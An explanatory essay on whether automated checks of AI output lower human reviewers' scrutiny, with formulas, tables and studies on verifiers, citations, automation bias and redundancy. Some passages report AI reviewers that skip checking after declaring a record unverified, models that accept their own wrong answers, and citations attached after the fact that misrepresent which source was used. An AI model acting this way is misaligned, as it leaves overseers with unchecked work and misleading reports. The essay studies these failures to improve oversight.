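# Do automated checks make people examine AI output less carefully?

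## Automated checks, human scrutiny and how each is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text and working code, but some of what they write is wrong. Developers have responded by adding automated checks, which are machine steps that test, grade or document AI output before a person reviews it. Several checks in a row are called layers. Checks remove errors, but they may also lead the reviewer to look less carefully, because the output has apparently been checked already. The question is whether reviewers relax enough to cancel the benefit. Engineers and psychologists were asking a version of this question about cockpits and process plants decades before language models existed.

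Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a report on a possible supplier. The model searches the web and writes a draft. It then rereads the draft, corrects any errors it finds, and adds a citation to each main claim. A second model reviews the result and passes it. The analyst reads the report and signs off on it.

Microsoft offers something close to this in an early-access programme. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on the company's product blog, gauravanand (2026) described a feature named Critique, in which one model plans the task, gathers material and writes a draft. A second model reviews the draft for the reliability of its sources, its completeness and its citations, then produces the improved report that the user receives. According to Microsoft's help page, the aim is a report that is "more reliable and easier to trust", though a product can deliver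 either of these without the other.

A Critique user sees finished prose with citations but no sign of where the two models disagreed. Neither Microsoft page describes a way to see the first draft, the claims that the second model flagged, or the parts it never examined. In Council, a related mode, two models each write a full report, and a cover letter shows the user where the reports agree and where they diverge.

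### What a pass certifies

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, proposes judging any check by where its standard of correctness comes from and what its verdict guarantees. Much of the argument depends on the difference between correctness and completeness. For example, substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not show that −2 is also one. Similarly, many checks can confirm what the model proposed but cannot detect what it left out.

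In a self-check, a model reviews its own output, and a pass means that the same model judged the output acceptable. Yin puts self-checks at the bottom of a six-level scale, with no guarantee, because the verdict depends on nothing outside the model. A model that gets a date wrong when writing may well get it wrong again when reviewing. Models can also check their own output without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3, a family of models trained to reason at length, compared with 1–2% of outputs from two older families.

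On its own, a citation shows only that the model attached a passage to a sentence. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) devised a test of whether the passage supports the sentence. A sentence s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". In their example, a passage that dates George Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the album *Wonderwall Music* to November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although the number 25 appears nowhere in the passage. The test deliberately does not assess truth. If the passage has the wrong birth date, a sentence that follows from it still passes, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

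A supporting citation also doesn't show that the model used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), by Wallat and colleagues, distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the sentence, from a faithful one, which the answer depended on. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" first and then attach any document containing the word. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) test for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They give a model a question and five passages, and note which passage it cites. Then they copy four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ask again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead,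 even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the citation. Correctness is enough for a reader who opens the source to check a sentence, but a reader who opens nothing, because they take the citations as a record of careful research, also relies on faithfulness.

A verifier is a separate model or program that judges whether output is correct. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes, matters most to the person who receives the output, because that person sees those answers as approved. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the verifier passes 90% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. The person then receives 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 94% of the answers they see are correct, up from 80%. Lu and colleagues call that difference the verifier gain.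 The 5 remaining errors may be harder to spot than the 15 the verifier stopped, since the verifier missed them.

Errors will be even harder to catch if the verifier resembles the model it grades. Lu and colleagues therefore treat verifiers from the same model family separately from those from other families. Yin goes further and argues that no second language model is an independent standard, since its mistakes may arise in the same way. Errors that several checkers tend to miss together are usually called correlated errors. Because of them, adding checkers helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

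Code is commonly checked with a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the outputs the program should give. A pass shows that the program behaves as expected on those inputs, but not that it works on others or that the expected outputs are what the user wanted. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) adds that superficial variations in code can make such tests fail a good program. Yin still rates execution well above self-review, because the result of running code does not depend on a model's opinion. That advantage shrinks when one model writes both the program and the tests, because both can contain the same misreading of the task. More generally, *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) notes that language-model verifiers can judge a wide range of things but make mistakes, while executable checks are reliable but often limited in what they can judge.

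Proof checkers are the strictest automated checks. A program such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a pass certifies that the formal statement is proved. The program doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language, and often a model wrote that translation too. A proof can pass even when the translation is wrong. For example, a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 3 and less than 2 is easy to prove but worthless, because there are no such numbers. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds numerical tests and a search for such vacuous statements, and these exposed translation defects that every model judge had missed. The added checks can also fail, for instance when a numerical test ties a variable to the wrong quantity, and the method still uses human reviewers.

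### Scrutiny and what it catches

A label that reads "verified" doesn't show what the check left untested. Reviewers who knew what was untested could focus on that. If a proof checker had accepted a proof, they could skip the steps and compare the theorem with the plain-language claim. If a check had found that the citations support the text, they could assess the quality of the sources.

Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into finding errors. Researchers measure it indirectly, by how long the person spends on an item, how much of an image they look at, and how many sources they open or figures they look up. All of these measures can mislead, because a person can open a source, for example, without taking in what it says. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that making control-room operators keep a log was a classic way to keep them attentive, but that "people can write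 down numbers without noticing what they are".

The results of scrutiny are measured by the detection rate and the number of escaped errors. The detection rate is the share of errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer catches. An escaped error is one that passes every automated and human check and goes into use. When an automated check changes how many errors reach the reviewer, the detection rate can fall even as fewer errors escape. Suppose a batch of reports contains 20 errors and a person working alone catches 10, so 10 escape. If a check removes 15 errors and the person, now less careful, catches only 1 of the remaining 5, the detection rate drops from 50% to 20%, but only 4 errors escape. If a poor check removes just 4 errors and the person catches 4 of the remaining 16, 12 escape, which is 2 more than without the check. The break-even detection rate is the rate below which adding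 a check lets more errors escape.

Many experiments ask people how much they trust the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without distinguishing right advice from wrong.

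People's attitudes to AI can even contradict their behaviour. The interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) includes students who thought AI was terrible at maths but relied on it because it was the only help available at two in the morning.

Trust ratings, checking behaviour and caught errors are different outcomes, and any of them can change without the others. A "verified" badge might raise readers' trust without changing how often they open sources. A reader might open every source and still miss an error because it is an omission, which has no citation to open. A critique that points to the one weak paragraph might help readers catch more errors in less time.

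Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which participants typically decide alone, then see the AI's advice and decide again. This makes changes of mind easy to observe, but it also requires independent thinking that a busy analyst might skip, so these experiments may understate how much people relax their scrutiny in ordinary work. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so it remains unclear how professionals would behave.

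### Automation bias

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers install automatic control because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and people do not monitor a system well after it has run acceptably for a long time. A computer may also weigh more factors, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. An analyst reading a report is in a better position, because the analyst can stop, open a source and spend an afternoon checking it. But like the operator, the analyst has little reason to check carefully after a long run of acceptable output.

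Psychologists who studied pilots later named part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of other available evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes as its model a definition from a 1998 cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. In a flight simulation, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and pilots did so despite the evidence of their instruments. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot using autopilot overlooks a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows.

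The analyst would make a commission error by changing a correct revenue figure because the second model flagged it as wrong, and an omission error by leaving a wrong figure alone because the second model didn't flag it. Omission errors are the main risk when a system delivers only a clean final report, because the reader sees no warnings about particular claims and may take that as a sign that the claims are correct.

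Related research used the word complacency to mean that people detect malfunctions less well under automation than under manual control. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which had mostly been kept separate, and proposed a single model to explain both. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks as well, such as interpreting electrocardiograms with computer help, so an analyst who reads one report at a time could also be affected. Researchers still disagree about whether bias and complacency are separate things. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, acknowledge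 the dispute and use the terms interchangeably.

Jovchevski and colleagues instead distinguish weak from strong automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the cue without consulting accessible evidence against it. Their example is medical students who used simulated prescribing software and followed its wrong advice after looking up too little of the information that could have shown it was wrong. In strong automation bias, the person follows the cue even after attending to the contrary evidence. Their example is an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells with and without AI help, and sometimes gave up a correct estimate of their own for a wrong one from the AI.

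One objection to the strong kind is that an unsure expert who defers to a system with a good record may be behaving sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data underrepresent people with irregular incomes, but still lets the system overrule a favourable judgement of such an applicant. The example is convincing because the officer knows of a specific flaw, but it applies less well to the pathologists. Deferring to a system that is usually right will sometimes replace a correct judgement with a wrong one, so the reversal alone does not show that deferring was a bad policy.

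Even with that doubt, the distinction helps interpret experiments. People with weak bias should open fewer sources or spend less time checking. Strong bias may not change those measures, because the person still looks at the sources, and requiring people to open them would not reduce it.

Both kinds presuppose that someone with the right expertise could have found contrary evidence. If a reviewer has forty reports to approve by noon, or no access to the sources, a missed error is the fault of these working conditions rather than bias. Scrutiny can also fall because people put less effort into shared tasks (social loafing) or perhaps because errors have become rare. When targets are rare, people also miss a larger share of them (the low-prevalence effect). Scrutiny can also fall for a good reason, since looking for the remaining errors may be a waste of time if a check has removed most of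 them.

The evidence has to show whether people check less when output has already passed an automated check, and whether more errors escape. To test the first, an experimenter can give people the same output with and without the check's verdict and record what they open, what they look up and how long they take. This design can't answer the second question, because it leaves out the errors that the check would have removed. Answering that question requires running the check on material with known errors, counting the errors that remain after both the check and a person have finished, and comparing that count with the count for a person working alone.

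## When reduced checking cancels the benefit of an automated check: the theory

An automated check does harm if it makes the reviewer so much less careful that more errors escape than without it. Suppose a fraction q of outputs contain an error, and a reviewer working alone catches a share h of those errors. The escape rate, meaning the fraction of outputs with an uncaught error, is then q(1 − h). Now add an automated check that removes a share c of the errors before the reviewer sees anything. Errors remain in q(1 − c) of the outputs, and the reviewer, who may be looking less carefully, catches a share h′ of them. The escape rate becomes q(1 − c)(1 − h′).

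The check does net harm if the second rate is higher than the first, which happens when

h′ < (h − c) / (1 − c)

The right-hand side is the break-even detection rate. It does not depend on the error rate q, so it is the same whether one output in ten is wrong or one in a thousand.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors alone. If the check removes half of the errors, the reviewer would have to catch fewer than 20% of the rest before more errors got through than without the check. If the check removes only a fifth, that threshold is 50%, so a modest drop in the reviewer's detection rate is enough to do harm. Weak checks are therefore riskier, at least if they reassure people about as much as strong checks do. When the check catches at least as large a share of errors as the reviewer did alone (c ≥ h), even a reviewer who approves everything unread lets through no more errors than before.

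| Share of errors the check removes | Break-even if the reviewer alone catches 30% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| 20% | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | no harm possible | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | no harm possible | no harm possible | no harm possible |

An automated check is riskier when reviewers are careful, because their scrutiny can fall further. A check that removes half of the errors cannot hurt an organisation whose reviewers would otherwise catch 30% of them, even if they stop reviewing, but it can if they would otherwise catch 80%.

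The formula weights all errors equally. If a check fixes twenty misspelt names but reassures the reviewer, who then misses one wrong revenue figure, the report has fewer errors but may be worse. The share c must also be net of any errors the check adds, since a check that rewrites text, as the second model does in Microsoft's Critique, can introduce new ones.

### Errors that the check and the reviewer both miss

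An automated check can lower a reviewer's detection rate even if the reviewer is just as careful, because it changes which errors are left to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and the reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. The reviewer then catches 60 errors and misses 40. Now suppose a check first removes 45 of the obvious errors and 5 of the subtle ones. With the same effort, the reviewer catches 12 of the 15 remaining obvious errors and, on average, 10.5 of the 35 remaining subtle ones. The detection rate falls from 60% to 45%, but the number of missed errors also falls, from 40 to 27.5. Someone who measured only the detection rate might wrongly conclude that the check had made the reviewer careless.

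In the same example, the check misses 50% of the errors and the reviewer alone misses 40%. Their misses are correlated because the subtle errors are hard for both to catch, so 27.5 errors in 100 get past both, rather than the 20 that multiplying the two miss rates would give. This happens even though neither checker influences the other.

A check can also remove mostly errors that the reviewer is likely to miss, and which errors it removes can matter as much as how many. If it removed 15 obvious errors and 35 subtle ones, still 50 in total, the same reviewer would catch 37.5 of the remaining 50 and miss 12.5.

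A weak check leaves little room for the reviewer to become less careful, and overlap between the errors it catches and those the reviewer would have caught leaves even less. Suppose the check removes 18 obvious errors and 2 subtle ones out of 100. The reviewer's detection rate falls from 60% to 56% with no loss of effort, because the remaining errors are harder to find on average, and the break-even rate is 50%. The reviewer now catches 45 of the remaining 80 errors. If inattention makes the reviewer miss more than 5 of those 45, the organisation would have been better off without the check.

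Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) stand for the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. The chance that two randomly picked versions both fail on the same input is the average of θ². If the versions failed independently, it would be the square of the average of θ, which is lower by the variance of θ. So even teams that never communicate write programs that fail independently only if every input is equally hard. The proof covers checkers drawn from a single population, which can never fail together less often than independent checkers would. A person and a program may have different weaknesses, which is how the better outcome of 12.5 escapes can arise.

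The extreme case is a backup identical to the thing it backs up. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The guidance software generated a number too big for the computer, which shut down and handed over to a second computer running the same software. The second computer shut down milliseconds later for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. A language model checking its own output is close to this arrangement.

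Using a different model as the verifier helps less than it would if models made their errors independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. In a separate panel of ten judges built from smaller models, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Those ten judges have the statistical weight of about 3.5 independent ones under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Hossain and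 colleagues caution that the 3.5 figure does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more overlap in errors among accurate models, and substantially more among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a developer made almost no difference among leading models, so buying a verifier from another company may not make its errors much more independent. Using a different type of verifier may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated grader, although disagreement among the human raters who set the standard could explain part of that. The overlap that matters for a human reviewer is between the machine's misses and their own, and agreement among machines does not establish how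 large that is.

### How much checking is worth a reviewer's time

So far h′ could be anything. A model by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo predicts it from the cost of checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds the error 63% of the time and ten minutes 86% of the time, so each extra minute yields less than the one before. The formula comes from naval search theory of the 1940s, where it described a lookout scanning steadily with no idea where the target was.

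An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs D minutes later, for whoever has to deal with it. The reviewer chooses V to make the expected total as small as possible:

V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)D]

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute, on average, of later trouble. The saving is (q(D − R)/κ)e^(−V/κ), which shrinks as V grows. Setting it equal to one minute gives the best checking time:

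V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(D − R)

If the error rate q is below q†, no amount of checking is worthwhile. If q is above q†, the escape rate (the chance that a draft still contains an error when the reviewer stops) is q × e^(−V*/κ), which equals q†. So as long as checking is worthwhile, the escape rate does not depend on how good the drafts are.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5, the repair time is 10 minutes and the later loss is 600 minutes, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

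| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

An automated check that halves the error rate from 10% to 5% saves this reviewer about three and a half minutes a draft, but just as many errors escape review. The break-even formula agrees. With h at 91.5% and c at 50%, the threshold is 83%, which is the rate the reviewer relaxes to.

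All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when 5% are will review each one for 50 seconds instead of nearly nine minutes, and 4.2% of drafts will go out wrong. If the automated check had reduced the error rate from 10% to 5%, a reviewer without it who knew the error rate was 10% would have let through a fifth as many wrong drafts.

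Lijo gives the net loss from such a mistake as κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, where m is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate. For m = 5, the loss is about 12 minutes after subtracting the time saved. Overestimating the rate fivefold loses only about 4 minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure of the rate does better to overestimate it. Measuring the true rate also takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

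Lijo tested parts of this on AI reviewers. One model drafted short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings, and Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each brief with a tool that looked up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

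When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer model checked more as the rate rose. Lijo's model predicts a gradual increase, but the reviewer looked up either all nine lines or none in 96% of reviews. In the test of misplaced trust, 30% of the drafts were wrong but the instructions said 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the record unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so errors got through only because it hadn't looked up those lines.

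Lijo says the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The AI reviewer calculated with costs given in its instructions, whereas a person has to guess what a missed error will cost and how good the check is, and also gets bored. The result does matter for systems in which one model reviews another, because an automated reviewer can also check less carefully.

### How far the constant escape rate depends on the assumptions

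The escape rate stays exactly constant only under certain assumptions. In Lijo's basic model, the reviewer commits to a checking time in advance. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong and 0.84% when 2% are, so it is slightly higher when drafts are better. The rate also varies with draft quality when the search curve has a different shape, although excessive trust never reduced escapes in any of Lijo's comparisons.

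In the model, all errors are also equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 10% of drafts are wrong, and that half of the errors are easy, taking 2.5 minutes to find on average, while the other half are hard, taking 10. With the same costs as before, the best checking time is 11.9 minutes, and 1.6% of drafts go out wrong. If an automated check removes all the easy errors, the best time falls to 10.8 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out wrong rises slightly, to 1.7%. The reviewer is right to stop sooner because there is less to find, but stopping sooner lets a few more of the hard errors through.

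*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models teams of inspectors who each choose how carefully to monitor a system, knowing that the others may catch what they miss. Each added inspector makes the others less careful. Whether failures become rarer depends on how steeply the effort required rises as inspectors reduce their miss rates. Adding inspectors makes the system safer if, after an inspector has halved their miss rate, cutting it by one more percentage point takes more than twice as much effort as it did before the halving. It makes the system less safe if that point takes less than twice as much. The same condition applies when the added inspector is a machine. Under Lijo's search formula, the effort exactly doubles, so the gain from the extra check and the loss from reduced care cancel.

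With a flatter cost curve, even a rational reviewer who knows the true error rate can let more errors escape once a check is added. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) illustrate their model with a reviewer whose detection rate equals effort and whose cost is half the square of effort. Suppose this reviewer gets a fixed reward for each correct output, large enough that they catch 80% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong. If a check lowers the share of wrong outputs to 5%, the reviewer will catch only 40% of the remaining errors, and the share of all outputs with an uncaught error will rise from 2% to 3%. These curves, like Lijo's, are chosen for convenience, and only measurement can show which are closer to the behavior of a person reading an AI report.

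Lijo also assumes that the reviewer takes into account all the time later lost to an error, though often someone else loses that time. If an escaped error takes up 600 minutes of the organisation's time but only 60 of the reviewer's, the error rate above which the reviewer checks drafts rises from 0.85% to 10%, and drafts with a lower rate go out unread. Far more errors escape, but the automated check doesn't cause the increase, because reducing the number of errors that reach the reviewer still doesn't increase the number that escape.

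*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes how better AI can lower quality when the worker and the organisation have different interests. In its model, the worker decides whether to do the task or delegate it to the AI, as well as how much to check. The best choice for the worker is nearly always to do all of the work or none of it, so a slight improvement in the AI can move someone from one to the other. People who are poor at spotting errors then delegate with little or no checking. In the numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking makes the results worse, even though it is a sensible choice given the worker's own interests. An automated check might also lead people to delegate in this way, if their alternative to reviewing a checked report was to write it themselves.

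Paying reviewers for accuracy is a poor remedy when errors are rare, because reviewers' effort changes the outcome only when the AI was wrong. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a simple bonus for correct output has to grow roughly tenfold to maintain the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. They propose planting known errors and rewarding reviewers for catching them.

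### When the skill of checking fades

In all of these models, the reviewer's ability is fixed. But over time, people who rarely check without help may lose the ability to do so. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that loses 15% of its checking skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. Practice takes extra time because someone has to do by hand what the machine would do faster.

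Detection depends on the combined evidence from the person and the checker. Gan and Gan measure each contribution as the square of d′, a standard index of how well an observer can tell errors from sound work, and add the two. The more the checker contributes, the less an extra unit of human skill improves detection, so the organisation pays for less skill. Gan and Gan compare three checkers after a long period without an outage.

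| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine practice kept | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the person contributes 0.73 to the total and the checker contributes 16. Losing the checker therefore cuts d′ from about 4.1 to 0.85. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Gan and Gan assume, detection falls from 99.3% to 21.5%. Recovery begins as soon as the outage does, because the organisation starts retraining people immediately.

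The model assumes no complacency. The organisation foresees the loss of skill, bears the whole cost of every missed error, and still prefers to keep no routine practice. That choice is right on average. Over a long run in which the checker is out of action 20% of the time, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During outages, however, the organisation with the strongest checker does worse, missing 41.3% of errors against 23.0%. The better checker therefore reduces missed errors overall unless errors cluster in the outages, which could happen if, for example, one software update both disabled the checker and introduced new faults.

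Gan and Gan chose their parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Their central assumption is that a better checker makes human skill less useful. In their model this holds whenever the working checker catches at least half of the errors without skilled help, but some tools make an expert's judgement more valuable. The model also measures time from when people recognise the outage, so it leaves out the period when a checker has quietly stopped working on a new type of document and nobody has a reason to begin retraining. There is little field evidence. Doctors in a colonoscopy study found less without AI once they had grown used to it, but changes in effort or in the patients could also explain that.

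Fading skill also complicates the break-even formula. Suppose an organisation switches off a long-used check for a day to measure h, the share of errors its reviewers catch alone. They will catch a smaller share than they would have if they had kept practising, so the measured h will be too low. This lowers the break-even rate and makes the check look safer than it is.

### Redundancy and false security

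Correlated errors and reduced effort both appear in an older argument about nuclear guards. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons. An additional guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, and one insider can defeat all the other guards at once. Guards who know that others are on duty may put in less effort. And people who feel well protected may take more risks.

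Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that Sagan's figures for the second reason depend heavily on the assumption that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by a fixed 15 percentage points. If a lone guard is 75% effective, two guards together then reach 84%, four reach 76% and six reach zero. If each additional guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, protection rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. Bunn observed that there were no public data on how effectiveness actually changes as guards are added, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear plants already staged.

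Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms in a security force that keeps hiring until people feel safe. Insider threats made security decline as the force grew. Reduced effort mostly wasted resources and made the insider problem worse. Ghaffarzadegan reports that extra risk-taking did not cause a reversal by itself, but it left the system with little protection if an insider attacked.

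Unlike a guard, a test suite or proof checker works the same way whether or not a person will look at the output later. Adding one can therefore reduce only the person's effort, and the break-even formula gives a limit on the harm. That limit does not apply to layers of human approval, and Lijo's experiment suggests that it may not apply to layers of language models either. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) mentions that NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each of them less careful. They may equally have shared a blind spot, and a single case cannot show which explanation is right.

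Sagan's main example of false security, which appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the space shuttle *Challenger*. A critical joint in the shuttle's booster had two seals, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stop the first seal from closing properly. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle exploded. In Sagan's account, the managers treated the two seals as independent when one cause could disable both. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's growing tolerance of risk.

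People who trust the checks may take more risk by producing and approving more AI output. The break-even formula does not capture this because it applies to each output separately. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people write them, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The number of harmful approvals rises by half, even though each decision is more reliable. Whether the public is worse off also depends on how much good the additional sound approvals do.

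## Tests of how many errors automated checks catch

The larger the share of errors that an automated check removes, called c, the more a reviewer can relax before the check does harm. Researchers can measure c without human reviewers by running the check on work whose errors they already know. They count the wrong answers it stops and the wrong answers it passes. They also count the right answers it rejects, because a check that rejects everything stops every error. Stopping an error doesn't remove it if the system then replaces the wrong answer with another wrong one.

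### Self-checks

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured both review and revision. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and solved 52. A reviewer model, which did not have the correct answers, accepted or rejected each solution, and Flash-Lite then revised each rejected solution once using the reviewer's critique. Tanveer compared a self-check, in which Flash-Lite reviewed its own solutions, with a review by gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family.

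| | Self-check | Reviewer from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers left at the end | 42 | 36 |

Flash-Lite caught 85% of its own errors, but its self-check reduced the number of errors by only an eighth, to 42. The outside reviewer caught 56% and reduced the number by a quarter, to 36. The sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance, and both reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. If a person working alone would catch 60% of errors, they would still have to catch 54% of those left after the self-check to avoid ending up with more errors than without it, so they could be only slightly less careful.

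Flash-Lite's self-check rejected 18 correct answers. This did little damage only because the model kept 15 of them. It replaced the other three with wrong answers.

With the same verdicts, c would be very different if the system withheld rejected answers instead of revising them. The self-check would then pass 41 answers, 34 of them right, and the outside reviewer would pass 72, 51 of them right. The self-check would remove far more errors, but it would also withhold a third of the right answers. Interpreting a catch rate therefore requires knowing what the system does with the items it rejects.

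Other models often accept their own wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge, in a fresh session, whether their answers were correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of the other models, even though the prompt did not reveal which model had written them. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because in 79% of cases it made the same mistake or a compatible one. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, they corrected at most 6% of the initially wrong answers in any dataset. Medical images are a hard case, and the rate of accepting wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general subjects.

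Jin and colleagues propose a method called MirageCheck, in which the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one. It then looks for that detail with both answers hidden, and only afterwards decides. This narrower check cut false acceptance by about 15 points compared with the best method that only hid the first answer.

### Verifiers

Narrowing the question also helps a verifier judge a long proof. OSVerify, a method from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), separates proposing errors from validating them. The proposer divides the proof into parts, divides those again, and searches the whole proof and every part for possible errors. Many of its suggestions will be mistaken. The validator takes one suggestion at a time, with the full proof in view, and classifies the error as imaginary, minor or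 serious enough to invalidate the proof. It judges each suggestion 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one suggestion reaches a set threshold.

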